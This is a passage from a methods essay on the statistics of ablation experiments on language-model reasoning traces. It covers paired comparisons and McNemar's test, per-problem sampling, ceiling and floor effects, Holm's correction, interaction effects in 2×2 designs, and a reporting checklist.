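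The gap could have other causes. The model might write more working in its replies in non-thinking mode, so that the 52% includes some reasoning. The developer's switch might change hidden instructions as well as the reasoning block. The scoring program might also fail to parse a larger share of the replies that follow an empty trace. The researcher can test most of these explanations by using the same token limit and instructions in both arms and reading a sample of the failures.

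Even if distribution shift causes the whole gap, its total effect remains unknown, because the non-thinking mode may also lower accuracy. If it does so by 5 points, the empty trace lowers accuracy by 11. If the 3-point difference isn't noise, the 55% with filler suggests that the non-thinking mode doesn't bring out everything the model can do in a single pass.

### Paired analysis

Every arm uses the same problems, so the researcher can compare outcomes problem by problem. These are the counts for the model's own trace and filler:

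| | Right with filler | Wrong with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Right with own trace | 510 | 330 |
| Wrong with own trace | 40 | 120 |

Let $b$ be the number of problems that the model solves only with its own trace, $c$ the number that it solves only with filler, and $n$ the total. The difference in accuracy and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{(b+c)/n - d^2}{n}}.$$

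With $b = 330$ and $c = 40$, the difference is 29 points and the standard error is $\sqrt{(0.370 - 0.084)/1000}$, or about 1.7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 25.7 to 32.3.

McNemar's test uses only the 370 problems on which the two arms' results differ. If neither arm were better, each of these problems would be equally likely to favour either arm, and a split of 330 to 40 would be practically impossible. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides this test in a free software library, along with most of the other methods needed here.

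Treating the two arms as separate samples would give a standard error of 2.0 points, so pairing makes little difference here. Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that pairing helps in proportion to how strongly the two sets of scores are correlated, so it helps most with mild controls. Suppose the model solves 70 problems only with its original trace and 40 only with a paraphrase. The paired standard error is 1.0 point, and the interval for the 3-point difference runs from about 1 to 5. Without pairing, it would run from −0.3 to 6.3, and the researcher couldn't tell whether the paraphrase had any effect. With 200 problems in the same proportions, even the paired interval would include zero.

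If the researcher decided beforehand that a change of less than 5 points in either direction would be negligible, the usual equivalence test checks whether the 90% interval for the difference lies within those bounds. Here the interval runs from 1.3 to 4.7 points, so the paraphrase lowers accuracy, but by a negligible amount. A non-significant difference alone would not have shown that the effect was negligible.

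### How many answers per problem

The uncertainty in a mean score comes partly from the choice of problems and partly from the variation in sampled answers from run to run. Sampling more answers per problem reduces only the uncertainty from that variation. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across problems. Sampling two answers per problem instead of one then cuts the variance of the mean score by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

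In a paired comparison, the random draw of answers often accounts for most of the uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found this to be typical across many pairs of models. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two models typically had to differ by 11 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the difference to be significant. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with many answers per problem reduced it to between 2 and 4. Two arms of an ablation share the same model, so similar reductions seem likely, but they depend on how differently the arms behave.

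Miller advises against removing the variation by setting the temperature to zero, even though this may take less compute, because it changes what the experiment measures. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between one third and one across the questions. Its expected score is 67%. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, and the score rises to 75%. An experimenter who samples answers in one arm and takes the most likely answer in the other would add such a shift to the apparent effect of the reasoning.

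Repeated answers to one problem are not independent observations. With five traces for each of 1,000 problems, the sample is still 1,000 problems, so the researcher should average the five scores for each problem and compute the standard error from those averages. Ignoring groups of related questions can also make the standard error much too small. In one reading-comprehension test, Miller's corrected standard error was three times the naive one. Ablations can create such groups by accident. If one borrowed trace replaces the real reasoning on 50 problems, any misleading number in it affects all 50.

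If every problem uses the same wording of a fake completion, adding problems narrows the interval around the result for that wording but doesn't show how the result would vary with other wordings. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied a similar problem in tests that use one language model to grade another. Standard errors that ignored variation between judges and prompts were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, and intervals based on them missed the true value more often as the data grew. Running five wordings on 200 problems each may therefore be more informative than running one wording on 1,000.

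The right error bar also depends on which questions the conclusion should cover. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The intervals above are for the wider population. If only these 1,000 problems mattered, the only uncertainty would come from randomness in sampling the answers. Two arms, like two models, can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions but not in the wider population.

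### Ceilings, memorised problems and unreadable answers

If a model already gets 97% of problems right without a trace, reasoning can add at most 3 percentage points. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) had this problem when it compared two answer formats for getting models to reject flawed mechanical designs. The models rejected 79 of 80 designs with one format and all 80 with the other. The researchers had decided before the first run that only a difference of at least 20 points would count, but the second format could improve on the first by at most 1.25 points. The result is not evidence that the format makes no difference on harder designs.

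A floor can also hide a difference between arms, because no control can lower the score on a problem the model can't solve even with its trace. Reporting the difference separately for easy, medium and hard problems shows where there was room for an effect. The researcher should assign those levels using data from outside the experiment, such as another model's scores. Sorting problems by their scores in one of the arms would make part of the difference appear or vanish by chance.

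Easy, one-step problems are also useful because they need no written reasoning, so a large drop on them is a sign of disruption. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* applied this idea to its own score for hidden reasoning, using single-step arithmetic and factual lookup. The score should have been near zero in all eight tests, but it was significantly positive in five. After adjusting for reply length, one result was still significant, but only marginally. Without these tasks, the researchers might have mistaken the effect of length for hidden reasoning.

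Memorised problems shrink the measured difference. Suppose the model has memorised the answers to 100 of the 1,000 problems and gets them right in every arm. On the other 900, it scores 82.2% with its own trace and 50.0% with filler, a difference of 32.2 points, compared with 29 across all 1,000.

Errors in reading answers can distort the result in either direction. If the scoring program misses 60 correct answers in the filler arm because the model wrote them in an odd format, the true difference is 23 points, not 29. Dropping unreadable replies from both arms doesn't fix this, because one arm may be left with easier problems. It is safer to read the failures by hand, then report the difference twice, once with unreadable replies counted as wrong and once with them left out.

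The analysis should count unfinished replies separately. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested a step-by-step protocol for diagnosing cases in traditional Chinese medicine. The protocol raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 0.27, but the entire gain came from cases where the model had previously failed to finish its reasoning. On cases it had reliably finished, the protocol slightly lowered its score. Someone who saw only the average might have concluded that the protocol made the model better at diagnosis.

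### Several comparisons at once

Seven arms allow 21 pairwise comparisons. If no arm differed from any other and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be about 66%. These tests share arms, so the exact figure would be different, but the risk of a false positive remains, and it grows if the researcher also tries several models, tasks and filler lengths.

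In Holm's correction, the researcher sorts $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Chandrahas applied it to a published ranking of nine models on MMLU. Of the eight gaps between neighbouring models, three were not significant after correction for all 36 possible pairs, even with 14,042 questions. Three is an upper limit, because he had only the overall scores and couldn't pair the models' answers.

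In the invented experiment, the paraphrase comparison gives a p-value of about 0.004. This is the largest p-value among the six comparisons with the model's own trace, so Holm's method compares it with 0.05, and it remains significant after the correction. But the correction is valid only if it covers every comparison the researcher made, including any left out of the paper.

A null test guards against the more basic mistake of treating run-to-run variation as an effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, and also includes changes with a known effect. The equivalent here is to run the own-trace arm twice. Suppose the two runs disagree on 90 problems, each solving 45 that the other misses. Then the 40 problems the model solved only with filler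 need no special explanation, such as reasoning that led it to a wrong answer, because a second attempt with ordinary reasoning would solve about as many of the problems the first attempt missed.

### When differences add up

Researchers often want to divide a total drop among its causes, and they can always do so arithmetically by moving through the arms in order. In the invented experiment, removing the answer line lowers the score by 6 points and replacing the rest with filler lowers it by another 23, for a total of 29. But the size of each share may depend on the order of removal.

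In one experiment, *The Last Word Often Wins* varied the steps and the answer line separately. Qwen 2.5-3B scored 100% when both were correct, 95% when only the steps were wrong, 40% when only the answer line was wrong, and 2% when both were wrong. How much of the 98-point loss is attributed to each depends on which is made wrong first. If the steps are, they account for 5 points and the answer line for 93. If the answer line is, it accounts for 60 and the steps for 38. The effects are far from additive, since adding the losses from each change on its own would predict 35% accuracy with both wrong, not 2%.

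A 2×2 design can test for this directly. The researcher in the invented experiment adds an eighth arm, in which the same filler follows the model's own trace, to separate the effect of relevant content from that of familiar format. The model scores 80% in this arm.

| | Familiar format | Filler added |
|---|---|---|
| Own trace | 84% | 80% |
| No trace | 52% (non-thinking mode) | 55% |

The content adds 32 points in the familiar format and 25 among the filler. The filler costs 4 points when the trace is present and adds 3 when it is absent, perhaps because a model with a full solution has no use for the extra positions. The interaction is

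$$(84 - 52) - (80 - 55) = 7 \text{ points}.$$

If the eighth arm had scored 87%, the filler would have added 3 points in both rows. The researcher could then have corrected the 29-point difference between the own trace and the filler to 32 points and reported one value for the content. Because the interaction is 7 points, there is no single value, and an honest report gives both figures with the format for each.

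An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines the noise of four arms instead of two. Without pairing, the standard error here is about 2.8 points, so the interval runs from 1.5 to 12.5. An experiment large enough to detect a difference can easily fail to detect an interaction of the same size, so that failure is not evidence that the effects are additive.

Whether two effects seem to interact can also depend on whether the researcher compares percentages or odds. A change that doubles the odds of a right answer raises accuracy from 50% to 67%, but only from 90% to 95%. Two effects that each multiply the odds by a constant factor will therefore seem to interact when the researcher subtracts percentages, especially near a ceiling. In this example, the content multiplies the odds by 4.8 in the familiar format and by 3.3 among the filler, so there is still an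 interaction on the odds scale.

Not every control fits into such a design. An empty trace, for example, has no content to add to a full one.

*Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects* (Lund, Vase and colleagues, 2014) reports a medical experiment that tested all four cells of a 2×2 design. Volunteers received four painful injections of salt water in the jaw muscle, two with the anaesthetic lidocaine and two without. Each version was described once as containing a painkiller and once not. In the 46 volunteers who finished, lidocaine given without their knowledge reduced the pain score by about 4,650 units, and expectation alone reduced it by about 1,630. Together they reduced it by 5,455, less than the 6,279 expected if the two effects simply added. An ordinary trial would subtract the placebo effect from the combined effect and put the drug's effect at about 3,830 units,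 18% less than when it was given secretly. The evidence for an interaction is thin (p = 0.049), and the interaction may partly reflect a ceiling on pain relief, since pain cannot fall below zero.

An interaction can even reverse the sign of an effect. Liu and colleagues tested a protocol that combines a chain of causal analysis with a strict answer format. The chain lowered scores without the format and raised them with it. A researcher who had tested the chain under only one of these conditions would have recommended or rejected it depending on the condition.

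### A trivial control that beat the treatment

An active comparator can show that an explanation is wrong, as well as correct an estimate. Jehu-Appiah had earlier reported that language models reason differently in E-Prime, a form of English without the verb "to be". He proposed that the missing verb forced models to spell out relationships that "is" would leave implicit. That study compared E-Prime only with ordinary prompting, so he ran a second one with better controls, *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints* (Jehu-Appiah, 2026). He planned 15,600 trials: 130 reasoning problems, four attempts at each, six models and five conditions. One condition banned 20 words such as "very" and "just", which have no logical function. Before scoring any trials, he recorded a prediction that this ban would have no effect.

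| Condition | Accuracy | Change from control |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint (control) | 83.0% | – |
| E-Prime: no "to be" | 86.7% | +3.7 points |
| Advice on checking assumptions and logic | 87.2% | +4.2 points |
| No "to have" | 88.4% | +5.4 points |
| No "very", "just" and similar words | 89.7% | +6.7 points |

The ban on trivial words helped more than the ban on "to be", so the special role of that verb can't be what produces the improvement. "To be" could still have a weaker effect on top of some general effect, but these results don't support that. With only the first two rows, the study would have seemed to support the theory.

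The constraints do seem to help overall, since all four treatments still beat the control after Jehu-Appiah accounted for the similarity between attempts at the same problem. The ranking of the four is much less certain. The main analysis of 11,919 trials excludes unreadable replies and those that broke a ban. Nearly half of the first attempts in E-Prime broke its ban, and the ones that didn't may have come from easier problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the largest gain from the trivial ban, from 58.8% to 83.1%, but only 182 of its 520 planned control replies were usable. When it is left out and the other five models are weighted equally, all four treatments fall between 88.0% and 90.5%. Of the four treatments, the trivial ban helped Claude Sonnet 4 the least, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with it than without it.

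Jehu-Appiah proposes that any constraint helps by pushing a model away from its most fluent phrasing. He formed this idea after seeing the data, and other differences between the prompts could also explain the result. The constrained prompts were longer, and only the control prompt asked for "clear, natural English". Banning words the model would never have used, such as the names of rare minerals, would keep the length and form of the instruction without making the model avoid anything. If that also raised accuracy, his explanation would fail, as the earlier one did.

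### A reporting checklist

Medicine has a checklist for describing placebo and sham controls, *TIDieR-Placebo*, meant for use alongside general guidelines for reporting trials. Trial reports often omit such details. *Descriptions of sham acupuncture in randomised controlled trials* examined 609 trials and found that only 15.8% reported any evaluation of blinding, and none reported whether the researchers had modified the sham during the trial. *Blinding and sham control methods in trials*, a review of non-drug treatments for pain, found that only about a third of studies gave any rationale for their control, and that the rationale was rarely detailed enough for readers to understand the control's design.

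A report of an ablation on written reasoning should do the following:

1. Name the target quantity and the decision that it informs.
2. Explain why each control suits that quantity, and what else the control changes.
3. Print the exact text of each control, with its length, its position in the prompt and who or what wrote it.
4. Give the model version, reasoning settings, temperature and token limits, along with the prompt that elicits the answer.
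5. List every arm and every wording tried, including those that failed, and date any change of plan.
6. Report the checks on each control, including accuracy with the model's own trace reinserted unchanged.
7. Give the average reply length in each arm, and the share of replies that contain reasoning where there should be none.
8. Count unreadable and unfinished replies in each arm, and show how their treatment affects the result.
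9. For each main comparison, give the number of problems solved only in one arm and only in the other, with a confidence interval for the difference.
10. State how many answers the model gave per problem, and how the analysis grouped them.
11. Say which comparisons were planned, how many the researchers made in total and how they corrected for the number.
12. Show results by difficulty, and describe any evidence that the model had seen the problems before.
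13. Test for an interaction before dividing a drop among several causes.
14. Put the control into the headline result: "accuracy fell by 29 points when filler replaced the trace", not "reasoning contributes 29 points".
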